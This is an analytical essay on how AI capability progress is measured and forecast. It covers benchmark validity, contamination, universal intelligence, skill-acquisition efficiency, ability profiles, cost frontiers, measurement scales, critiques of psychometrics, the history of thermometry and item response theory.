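| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Where definitions existed, 47.8% were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and many used whatever material was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

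The exact percentages are uncertain because the two reviewers who read each paper in a sample of 46 agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audit also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it may not describe the tests that forecasters use most. Still, nearly every paper had at least one weakness, and more careful reviewing probably wouldn't change that.

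A flaw in validity doesn't always distort a trend. If an awkward answer format lowers every model's score by five points, the slope is still right. An error that changes over time does distort the trend. Suppose the true scores in three successive years are 50, 55 and 60, and *contamination* (test questions or close copies turning up in the training data) adds 0, 4 and 8 points. The published scores are then 50, 59 and 68, and a forecaster will extrapolate a gain of nine points a year when the real gain is five.

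Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably inflated the rise in scores on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions. Answer formats and instructions can also distort a trend. Complicated instructions hurt weaker models most, which makes early scores too low and the trend's slope too steep.

### Universal intelligence

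Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to take the choice of problems away from the tester. Their *universal intelligence* is also a weighted average of performance, but over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E.

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is an environment, which answers each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward.
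- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference computer.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment whose shortest program is 5 bits long has a weight of 1/32, and one whose shortest program is 15 bits long has a weight of 1/32,768. Going from complete failure to mastery in the 15-bit environment would raise an agent's overall score only as much as improving by about 0.1 points out of 100 in the 5-bit one. Complex environments contribute significantly to the overall score only because there are so many of them.

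Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because E is infinite and even a single K(μ) generally can't be computed. Showing that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those never stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. A researcher who finds a short program therefore has an upper limit for K, but may never learn whether a shorter program exists.

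The reference computer causes another problem, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable agent, however foolish, there is a reference machine that gives it almost the highest possible score. So even a tester who doesn't choose the problems can affect the scores by choosing the machine. Most people would agree on which machines are unnatural, but the formula does not exclude them.

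Legg and Joel Veness approximated the measure in 2011 by sampling random short programs as environments and running several small learning agents in them. In principle, running agents from different years in the same sample would give comparable scores. But this would leave out most of AI's history, since a machine like Deep Blue accepts only chess positions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the theory differently, treating "universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. That seems the better use, because an endpoint can help define machine intelligence, but measuring a trend requires scores for systems well below it.

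### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can buy skill at any fixed task. With enough built-in knowledge or enough practice data, a system can score highly without being able to learn anything new. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Much simplified, a task on which the system reaches the required skill contributes

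generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the measure averages this over a range of tasks. *Priors* are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, *experience* is what it takes in while learning the task, and *generalisation difficulty* is how far the test goes beyond both.

Suppose two systems reach 80% on a new game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 2 million. A benchmark would rank them equal. By Chollet's measure, if neither system started with relevant knowledge, the faster learner is 100,000 times as efficient. If both started with knowledge equivalent to 1,000 practice games, the ratio drops to about 2,000. The result depends heavily on prior knowledge, which is the hardest part to measure. Chollet's full definition also expresses these quantities in terms of the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly.

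Chollet's practical test, ARC, gets around this by holding the priors roughly fixed. Its coloured-grid puzzles require little more than basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the solver sees only a few examples of each rule. ARC scores go back several years, but they measure performance on tasks. To convert them into efficiencies, a researcher would have to know what each model had learned before the test, and developers of leading models rarely disclose their training data.

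The test has also changed. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses games instead of the old puzzles, so scores on the two are not comparable. Its organisers record every AI run, and in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* they compared the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game to find out why the models failed.

### Profiles of abilities

Other researchers have given up on a single formula and measure a list of abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took theirs from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from the patterns of correlation in a century of human test results. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Each of ten abilities is worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100 stands for AGI.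 They scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
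| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 30 |

The projected date for a score of 100 depends on what the forecaster extrapolates. OpenAI released the models 29 months apart, and a straight line through the totals reaches 100 in early 2029. However, 10 of the 30 points gained came from reading, writing and mathematics, where scores are already at their maximum. Without those points, the pace is 20 points every 29 months, and the line reaches 100 in late 2030. If the forecaster extends each ability separately, the total never reaches 100, because three of the ten abilities did not improve.

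The same table supports all three answers, and two models are too few to show which is right or to estimate the error. Hendrycks and colleagues make no such forecast. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores because the total can mislead. A system could score 90 in total but zero for long-term memory storage, leaving it with a kind of amnesia that would severely limit its use.

The framework describes tasks rather than fixing a set of questions. People grade each system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This protects the measure from models trained to pass one particular test, but it makes scores harder to compare over many years, because graders in 2023 and 2028 may use different tests and standards. Graders can go back and score an old model only while someone still has a working copy.

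*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, also presents a list of ten entries, but not the same ten. The list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). It has no separate entry for mathematics, and it omits speed because speed depends partly on hardware. Both teams started from research on human minds, and their lists differ because that research is unsettled.

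Burnell and colleagues want private test questions that an independent party has checked. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions. Each system's score on an ability would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms. A system above the median on all ten abilities would match at least half the sample on each one.

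So far Burnell and colleagues have drawn profiles only for hypothetical systems, which leaves their framework with no past results to extrapolate from. They think existing benchmarks are insufficient, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest to build the missing evaluations. Even when results exist, the percentage of people a system outperforms will stop showing progress once the system beats everyone in the sample. Tools will also complicate comparisons over time, because Burnell and colleagues evaluate the whole system, not just the model. A later system might do better on a test of historical knowledge only because it can search the internet.

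DeepMind's earlier framework, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), sorted systems into levels of performance, generality and autonomy. Levels are easier to assign to past systems because this requires only a rough idea of what each system could do. However, levels show only the order of stages, not how far apart they are.

In 2025, Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and others rated the questions instead of comparing systems with people. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as how much logical reasoning it takes, and had a language model rate thousands of existing benchmark questions on each, from 0 to 5 or above. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model solves 90% of questions at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, its ability is 3. A later model that solves half the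 questions at level 4 has an ability of 4, even if it was tested on different questions.

Bean and colleagues recommend the same kind of rating for GSM8K, to separate the effect of reading comprehension from that of reasoning. This kind of rating looks like the most promising of these approaches for a historical record, because anyone who has an old model's answers to each question can place the model on the scales without running it again. But the ratings are judgments about what a question demands, and a machine may reach the answer another way, as Sanghi and Dowe's program did. A statistical index of capability avoids such judgments by using only scores, but nobody decides in advance what the resulting number means.

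### Costs and the frontier

None of these measures of ability includes the price of a good result, except where Chollet counts experience. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, argue that it belongs in the measure. Their list of resources covers data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human labour, computation, network facilities and time. In the simplest case, the value of a system to a user is

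U = B(ψ) − Σ C(r),

where ψ is the system's performance, B(ψ) is the benefit the user gets from it, r is the amount of a resource that the system uses, and C(r) is what that amount costs. The sum runs over all the resources.

People spend these resources at different stages. Early speech recognition systems needed hours of adjustment for each new user, while later ones worked for anyone straight away. If the older kind cost $1 million to develop and $50 per user to adapt, and the newer kind cost $3 million and $5, the older kind would be cheaper up to about 44,000 users and the newer kind beyond that. If both recognised speech equally well, an accuracy benchmark would show no progress between them.

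Automation can burden people who had no say in adopting it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues mention automated call centres, which saved companies wages but frustrated customers and took up their time. A company that looked only at its own accounts would count this as progress, although many customers thought the service had got worse.

Because users value performance and resources differently, there is often no single U to track. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues then fall back on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of systems that no other system beats on one dimension while at least equalling them on the rest. Here is an invented example with two dimensions:

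| System | Year | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025 | 70% | $10 |
| B | 2025 | 70% | $1 |
| C | 2025 | 85% | $40 |
| D | 2026 | 70% | $0.10 |
| E | 2026 | 90% | $200 |
| F | 2026 | 80% | $60 |

A and B have equal scores, but B costs a tenth as much, so A is not on the frontier. In 2025 the frontier is B and C. *Progress* is an outward move of this frontier, which happens when a new system achieves a score that no earlier system matched or beat at the same or lower cost. D and E both move the frontier outward. F does not, because C had already scored higher at a lower cost.

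The amount of progress in 2026 depends on the measure used. The best score rose from 85% to 90%, but the best score for a dollar or less did not rise. The price of scoring 70% fell tenfold, while the price of scoring 85% stayed at $40. A forecaster would get a different trend from each of these measures.

F might still be an advance on a dimension the table leaves out, such as working without human supervision. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found a real example in MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. After 2014, researchers kept publishing systems that made more errors than humans, even though other systems had already reached human level. Error rates alone can't explain why. When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plotted error against power consumption for 22 papers, most systems were still off the frontier. The exceptions included some specialised chips designed to save energy.

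However, the more dimensions we compare, the less informative it is to say that the frontier has moved. With eight kinds of resource, almost any new system will be the best at some combination. To draw a trend line, a forecaster has to hold some dimensions constant and track the rest.

METR (2026) reviewed the ways of doing this in a July note. One can hold spending constant and compare scores, as most benchmark reports do. This works well only if extra spending soon stops raising the score. The score kept rising for AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, which solved almost no problems on the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

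Comparing the resources that systems use to reach the same score avoids having to choose a resource limit, but it gives no figure for a system that can't reach that score however much it uses. This is a serious gap, because much recent progress seems to consist of systems reaching scores that earlier ones couldn't. METR quotes a 2026 study of several generations of models, which found that the gains came mainly from completing more tasks, more reliably, and less from using fewer resources.

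*Cost-of-pass*, which Erol and others proposed in 2025, combines score and cost by dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. A model that costs 5 cents per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 50 cents, and one that costs 60 cents and succeeds 90% of the time has a cost-of-pass of about 67 cents. The first model is cheaper by this measure, which assumes that checking answers is free and that every retry has the same 10% chance of success. If the model instead always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, retrying doesn't help, so Erol and others calculate cost-of-pass separately for each problem.

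### The falling price of a fixed score

The best historical record of progress that accounts for resources is the price of reaching a fixed score. In 2025 Epoch AI analysed three years of results on six benchmarks and the prices of the models that achieved them. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen by a factor of 40 a year. Across benchmarks and score levels, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900. The fastest falls had all happened in the latest year, and Epoch AI was less sure that those would continue.

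Genewein and colleagues cite two lower estimates, a factor of 5 to 10 a year from Gundlach and others and an average of 13 from a 2026 analysis of reasoning, mathematics and science benchmarks. The differences compound when extrapolated. After three years, a job that costs $100 today would cost 80 cents at a factor of 5 a year, about 5 cents at 13, and less than a fifth of a cent at 40. Such a forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmark and score level.

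Prices also differ from costs. Genewein and colleagues point out that competition between providers has lowered prices, as have better hardware, better algorithms and more efficient ways of serving users. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed job falls about fourfold a year, more slowly than any of the price trends. Competition can reduce profit margins only so far, so the slower figure is probably safer to extrapolate over a long period.

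The unit of price also matters. Epoch AI's data give the price per million tokens, but reasoning models can use far more tokens per answer than older models did. A model that costs a tenth as much per token but uses twenty times as many tokens costs twice as much per answer.

Contamination can distort this price record as easily as it distorts scores. If a small, cheap model matches GPT-4's score partly because its training data included similar questions, the price of the score has fallen by more than the price of the ability. The small model would then do worse than GPT-4 on questions unlike those in the test. It is unclear how much of the measured fall in price comes from contamination, but the effect should be largest on old, widely published benchmarks, which have the longest price records.

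*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and others, 2025) notes that a state-of-the-art result on a benchmark can now cost thousands of dollars. METR quotes its conclusion that a fixed level of capability gets dramatically cheaper over time, while the best available performance requires ever higher spending.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this creates a lasting burden. If developers improve their models mainly by letting them think for longer, users must pay for that thinking every time, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users. In a reply, Epoch AI accepts that the cost per use can be high at first but doubts that it will stay high, because the price of reaching any given capability drops so fast. Both can be right, because a particular ability may be expensive for only a year or two after it appears, while anyone who wants the newest ability pays a high price every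 year.

Price records are useful for forecasting when an existing ability will become affordable. If the price falls fourfold each year, a job that takes $1 million of computation today will cost about $1,000 in five years. These records don't help with an ability that no system has yet, because it has no price until some system reaches the required score.

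## When it makes sense to say how much better a system is

Prices have a clear unit. Falls from $40 to $10 and from $4 to $1 both divide the price by four. Benchmark scores are harder to compare. A model that scores 60% is probably better than one that scores 40%, but it would be odd to call it 50% better. The gap in ability between them may also be larger or smaller than the gap between models that score 60% and 80%. Claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down depend on comparing such gaps.

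### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual vocabulary comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A British committee had argued for years about whether anyone could measure human sensations, without agreeing. In response, Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) proposed several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

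On an *ordinal* scale, only the order matters. Geologists rank the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10, but any other increasing numbers would work as well. On an *interval* scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the property. One can multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a *ratio* scale, zero means none of the property, so one can only multiply, as in converting feet to inches.

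Suppose some water warms from 10°C to 20°C and then to 40°C. The second rise is twice the first, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 104. But water at 40°C is not twice as hot as water at 20°C. The ratio of the two readings is about 1.5 in Fahrenheit and about 1.07 on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero.

Different claims about AI progress need different scales too. An ordinal scale is enough to say that this year's best model beats last year's. Saying that progress is accelerating requires an interval scale, because it compares this year's gain with last year's. Saying that progress is exponential requires a ratio scale, because percentage gains need a true zero. For example, an index that goes from 100 to 110 to 121 in successive years grows by 10% a year. If we subtract 90 from each value, which an interval scale allows, the index grows by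 100% and then 55%.

Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. He thought averaging their scores was strictly improper, but he didn't want to ban a practice that often gave useful results. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to statistical software that relies on Stevens's types to guide the analysis. They may well be right about that, but a forecaster who drops the rules about permitted statistics can still ask whether a conclusion would hold on another scale that fits the data equally well.

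### Four scores on several scales

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 50% in year 0, then about 73%, 88% and 95% in the next three years. The *odds* of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is the x in the logistic function.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |
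| Gain in percentage points | | 23.1 | 15.0 | 7.2 |
| Odds of success | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Progress is slowing sharply in percentage points, steady in log-odds and exponential in odds. It is equally correct to say that the same results show progress accelerating, because the error rate halves 0.9 times in the first year, 1.2 times in the second and 1.3 times in the third.

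Which of two averages is higher can also depend on the scale. If one developer's two models score 50% and 95.3%, and both of a rival's models score 73.1%, the rival has the higher average score (73.1% against 72.6%), but the first developer has the higher average log-odds (1.5 against 1).

A forecaster can rule out a straight line in percentage points, because it would soon pass 100%. That still leaves many scales. The closest rival to log-odds is the *probit* scale, which converts a score into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A score of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1, because 84% of the curve lies below that point. The four scores become 0, 0.62, 1.18 and 1.67. The best-fitting straight line through them is 0.03 + 0.557 × year. Here are both lines, converted back into scores:

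| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in log-odds | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |
| Line in probits | 51.2% | 72.2% | 87.4% | 95.6% |

The log-odds line fits perfectly only because I chose the scores that way would be no defence of it with real data, where chance alone would typically shift the earlier scores by two points on a benchmark of 500 questions. The probit line is never off by much more than one. Yet the lines give different dates for later targets:

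| Target score | Year, from log-odds | Year, from probits |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 6.6 |

The further the target lies beyond the data, the more the predicted date depends on the choice of scale. An error band based on the scatter around either line would not include this uncertainty. The problem is worst for people who need very reliable systems, such as a company that wants to run software without supervision. Another year of data would barely help to choose between the scales, since the lines predict 98.2% and 98.8% for year 4, or about nine and six wrong answers out of 500.

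Claims of acceleration are just as sensitive to the choice of scale. Progress that is steady in log-odds is slowing in probits, where the yearly gains are 0.62, 0.56 and 0.49. Some claims hold on both scales. If the scores were 50%, 60%, 75% and 95%, the gains would grow in percentage points, log-odds and probits, because the last two scales stretch the upper half of the range. A sudden break in a trend is also better evidence of acceleration than a gradual bend, because if a smooth curve relates two scales, the ratio of the speed just after the break to the speed just before it is the same on both. With only a few noisy scores, though, it is hard to tell a break from a bend.

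### Michell's challenge to mental testing

Psychologists face the same choice between curves when they use item response theory. Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, thinks they have skipped an earlier step, which is to show that the attribute is quantitative. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he distinguishes this scientific task from the practical task of finding ways to estimate the attribute's size. Stevens had defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, which let psychologists call a test score a measurement without ever doing the scientific task.

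*Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) argues that the whole field did this, partly because measurement made psychology look scientific and helped it win research money. *Thorndike's Credo* traces the habit to a 1918 maxim that whatever exists, exists in some amount and can be measured. It leads to what Michell calls the "psychometrician's fallacy", the belief that anything we can rank must be a quantity.

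An invented table shows what quantity requires beyond order. Three models take three sets of questions:

| | Set X | Set Y | Set Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 65% | 45% |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| Model C | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The order is consistent, because A is the best on every set and C the worst, and every model scores highest on X and lowest on Z. Assume that each model has an ability, each set has a difficulty, and the score depends only on the difference between them. A does better on Y than B does on X, so A's lead over B in ability must be larger than the gap in difficulty between Y and X. B does better on Z than C does on Y, so B's lead over C must be larger than the gap between Z and Y. Together, these mean that A's lead over C must be larger than the gap between Z and X. A should therefore do better on Z than C does on X, but A gets 45% on Z and C gets 50% on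 X.

No set of abilities and difficulties can produce this table, whichever rising curve converts the differences between them into scores. The table violates a condition that measurement theorists call *double cancellation*, one of a hierarchy of similar conditions. Michell explains that the informative comparisons are between a stronger test-taker on a harder question and a weaker one on an easier question. When the stronger test-taker has the easier question, we can predict who scores higher just from the order of the abilities and difficulties.

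Checking whether an item response model fits the data is usually a much weaker test, because test makers discard the questions that fit badly. Michell also points out a paradox. If chance played no part in the results, people would correctly answer every question up to their own level and none above it, and the results would only rank people and questions. The distances between people come from the assumed shape of the noise, so a perfectly precise test could not measure those distances.

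*Why psychometrics is not pathological*, a reply to Michell, argues that item response models use probabilities to handle measurement error, and that his criticisms are largely irrelevant to them. This is a fair defence of using such models, but it doesn't show that their intervals are real, since log-odds and probits handle the error in the four scores about equally well and give different intervals. Michell would accept the models from anyone who openly treated quantity as an untested assumption. It seems reasonable to ask the same of forecasters.

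*Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, by Larroulet Philippi, examines an argument from Michell's later work that would permanently rule out measuring abilities. Michell argues that the skills separating an easy mathematics question from a moderate one differ in kind from those separating a moderate question from a very hard one, so neither gap is larger than the other and they aren't equal either. Larroulet Philippi replies that this treats mathematical ability as just a collection of skills, in which case we often couldn't even rank two students with different skills. Many psychometricians instead think of ability as an underlying property that causes the test results, and such a property could turn out to be quantitative. They would still need a theory that makes quantitative predictions about it, and nobody has one for most human attributes.

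### Do AI benchmarks have units?

Lizka Vaintrob raises a similar doubt about AI benchmarks. Most of them are mixed collections of tasks, and the designer's choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. Vaintrob's example is FrontierMath, whose original version has 300 hard mathematics problems. If the best score rises by 20 points, a model has solved 60 more problems. Someone has to look at those problems to tell whether the model's mathematical ability improved greatly or it learned one technique that 60 similar problems happened to need.

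Vaintrob would use such benchmarks to rank models loosely and to record when a model first does something. They don't justify extending trend lines or saying that AI is halfway to some goal. Even ranking can be unreliable, because some models solve fewer of FrontierMath's easier problems than another model does but more of its hardest ones, much like Larroulet Philippi's two students.

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued that no measure of AI capability is known to be an interval scale. A measurement has to track the thing it measures, and that thing has to track what people care about. Both links can be loose if the aim is only to rank systems, but they must be almost exact to compare the sizes of gains. Running speed, for example, has an excellent unit, and faster players tend to be better at football, but nobody thinks that a player who runs 10% faster is 10% better at the game.

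Lewis finds a weakness in every popular measure. Perplexity has a precise scale, but how it relates to ability is unclear. The intervals of a capability index come from an assumed curve, and the exponential growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete may reflect how the time people take rises with difficulty.

Lewis thinks some claims about "how much" are meaningful. Most people would agree that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, although democracy has no unit. Similar judgments might support a claim that one AI advance was far larger than another, but they are too rough to predict dates.

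The argument is strongest against forecasts of general capability. Forecasting when a particular benchmark score will reach 90% requires neither link, but few people care about that score for its own sake.

### Winning odds as a unit

Chess ratings are the best candidate for a measure of ability with real units. The *Bradley–Terry* model gives each player a strength s, and the chance that A beats B is

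P = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A player who is twice as strong as an opponent wins at odds of 2 to 1. A strength of zero would mean always losing, so this is a ratio scale. An *Elo* rating R is the logarithm of strength, with 400 points for every factor of ten:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)).

A lead of 200 points therefore means a 76% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or masters. The best chess programs of the 1980s gained about 50 points a year, which multiplied their odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 each year. The model can also be tested. If A's odds of beating B are 10 to 1 and B's odds of beating C are 10 to 1, then A's odds of beating C should be 100 to 1, which A and C can check by playing each other.

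We can treat a benchmark as an opponent, with each right answer counting as a win for the system. The odds in the table of four scores are then Bradley–Terry strengths, and each yearly gain of one unit in log-odds equals about 174 Elo points. This is a good reason to prefer log-odds to probits only if the questions are about equally hard.

Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of −2 and half a difficulty of +2, and a model's ability rises steadily from 0 to 3 over three years. Its overall scores will be 50%, 61%, 74% and 86%. In log-odds these are 0, 0.45, 1.05 and 1.83, so the yearly gains are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.78. A forecaster would see progress speeding up, entirely because of the mix of questions. Analysing the questions one by one avoids the error, but it brings back the assumptions that Michell wants psychologists to test.

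Even a perfect scale of winning odds measures only how often a system wins. Lewis points out that if one model beats another in 99.9% of programming contests, or at odds of about 1,000 to 1, it needn't be 1,000 times better at programming. This matters less in chess, because being good at chess mostly means winning. But even in chess, the scale fails for the best programs. They never lose to people, so those games no longer show how much better the programs are. They also draw with each other so often that tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions.

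### Natural units and straight lines

Vaintrob is less concerned about measures with a natural unit, such as an AI agent's profits or how much faster people work with its help. We can understand a profit of $1,000 without a theory of intelligence. But dollars measure the agent's profit rather than its ability, and in a market where the winner takes nearly everything, a trading agent could earn ten times as much after a slight improvement. A forecast of profits can therefore be sound without showing how much better the agent has become.

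Another reply is that forecasters don't need to know what their axis means. A line may stay straight even if someone chose the axis because it made past results look straight. A forecaster can fit a line in log-odds, extend it by a year, convert the prediction back into a percentage and wait for the result. Whether the forecast is right doesn't depend on what log-odds measure. Farmer and Lafond worked in logarithms of cost, and thousands of hindcasts justify that choice better than any theory of scales.

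This seems right, but any steadily rising series becomes a straight line on a suitably stretched axis, so straightness in the past proves very little. An axis chosen in advance that kept predicting results across many benchmarks would be much stronger evidence. The method also gives dates only for scores, so to forecast when AI will be able to do a job, someone still has to decide which score corresponds to doing it. Even when that score is known to be 99.9%, the two lines through the four scores reach it 1.4 years apart.

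### How temperature became measurable

Optimists about measuring the mind often cite the history of temperature. Early instruments called thermoscopes showed only which of two things was hotter, while thermometers show by how much. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) argues that Joseph Black's work around 1760 made it possible to distinguish the two, and offers this history as a model for thinking about mental attributes.

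The difficulty was very like the one with benchmarks. Makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer and divided the space between them evenly, but different liquids gave different readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of that name, gives an example:

| Liquid | Freezing | | | | Boiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
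| Alcohol | 0 | 22 | 44 | 70 | 100 |
| Water | 0 | 5 | 26 | 57 | 100 |

An object that warms at a steady rate on the mercury thermometer warms faster and faster on the water thermometer. To find out which liquid expands evenly, we would already need to know the true temperatures.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature should be. On his scale water boiled at 80. A mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. De Luc concluded that mercury was best, but he had assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, an assumption John Dalton rejected.

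Henri Victor Regnault asked an easier question in the 1840s, whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Granados Mateo reports in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C. Regnault had shown that air thermometers were more consistent, but not that they were right. Lord Kelvin later defined an absolute scale from the theory of heat engines and revised it after James Joule's work on energy. Experiments on real gases then helped connect the definition to actual thermometers. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists use imperfect instruments to improve their theories, then use the theories to correct the instruments.

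They also had to measure temperatures beyond the range of ordinary thermometers, which is the closest parallel to forecasting. Josiah Wedgwood measured them by how much pieces of clay shrank, though he had no good reason to think that clay shrinks evenly. According to NYU, his critics' methods were as poorly established as his own, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Agreement between AI benchmarks is weaker evidence, because the benchmarks are less independent. Vaintrob suspects that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend may count as only about three independent ones.

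Lewis doubts that AI measurement will repeat the success of thermometry. AI has few fixed points like the freezing point of water, and some measures of AI rise in a straight line while others rise exponentially. By contrast, thermometers using most liquids disagreed only slightly. But the water thermometer disagreed greatly with the others, and physicists still settled on a scale.

The physicist Ernst Mach thought there was no fact about which liquid expands evenly until people chose one as the standard (*Measurement in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On a related view, the best standard is the one that makes the laws of heat simplest. If AI researchers found a scale of ability that gave simple laws for many different results, and not just one straight line over time, they could choose it for the same reason. They have some advantages over psychologists in looking for such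 a scale because, as Lewis notes, a model doesn't get tired, and researchers can reset it or disable parts of it to see what changes.

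## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

Researchers looking for simple laws that describe model ability need to score many models on one scale, but any single benchmark is too hard for some models and too easy for others. Item response theory addresses this by estimating the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. Educational testers use it to compare students who took different exams.

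### How different tests can share a scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applies this idea to whole benchmarks. It assumes that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right.
- C_m is the capability of the model.
- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
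- σ is the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a score.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

Suppose all slopes are 1, and model A scores 12% on a hard benchmark while model B scores 50%. The log-odds of 12% are about −2, so A's capability is about two units below the benchmark's difficulty. The log-odds of 50% are 0, so B's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty and is about two units above A's.

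A also scores 88% on an easier benchmark, so that benchmark lies two units below A and four below B. B has no score on the easier benchmark, but the formula predicts 98%. An older model, O, scores 27% on it, which places O one unit below the benchmark's difficulty. B is therefore five units above O, although the two have no benchmark in common.

With a slope of 2 on the hard benchmark, the same 12% would put A only one unit below B. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much slopes vary in practice. It compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the scale that Epoch AI now uses:

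| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner. If the best models gain 14 points a year on the capability index, they will go from 20% to 80% in less than a year on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

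The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change the predictions either. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit by convention, as with the Celsius scale.

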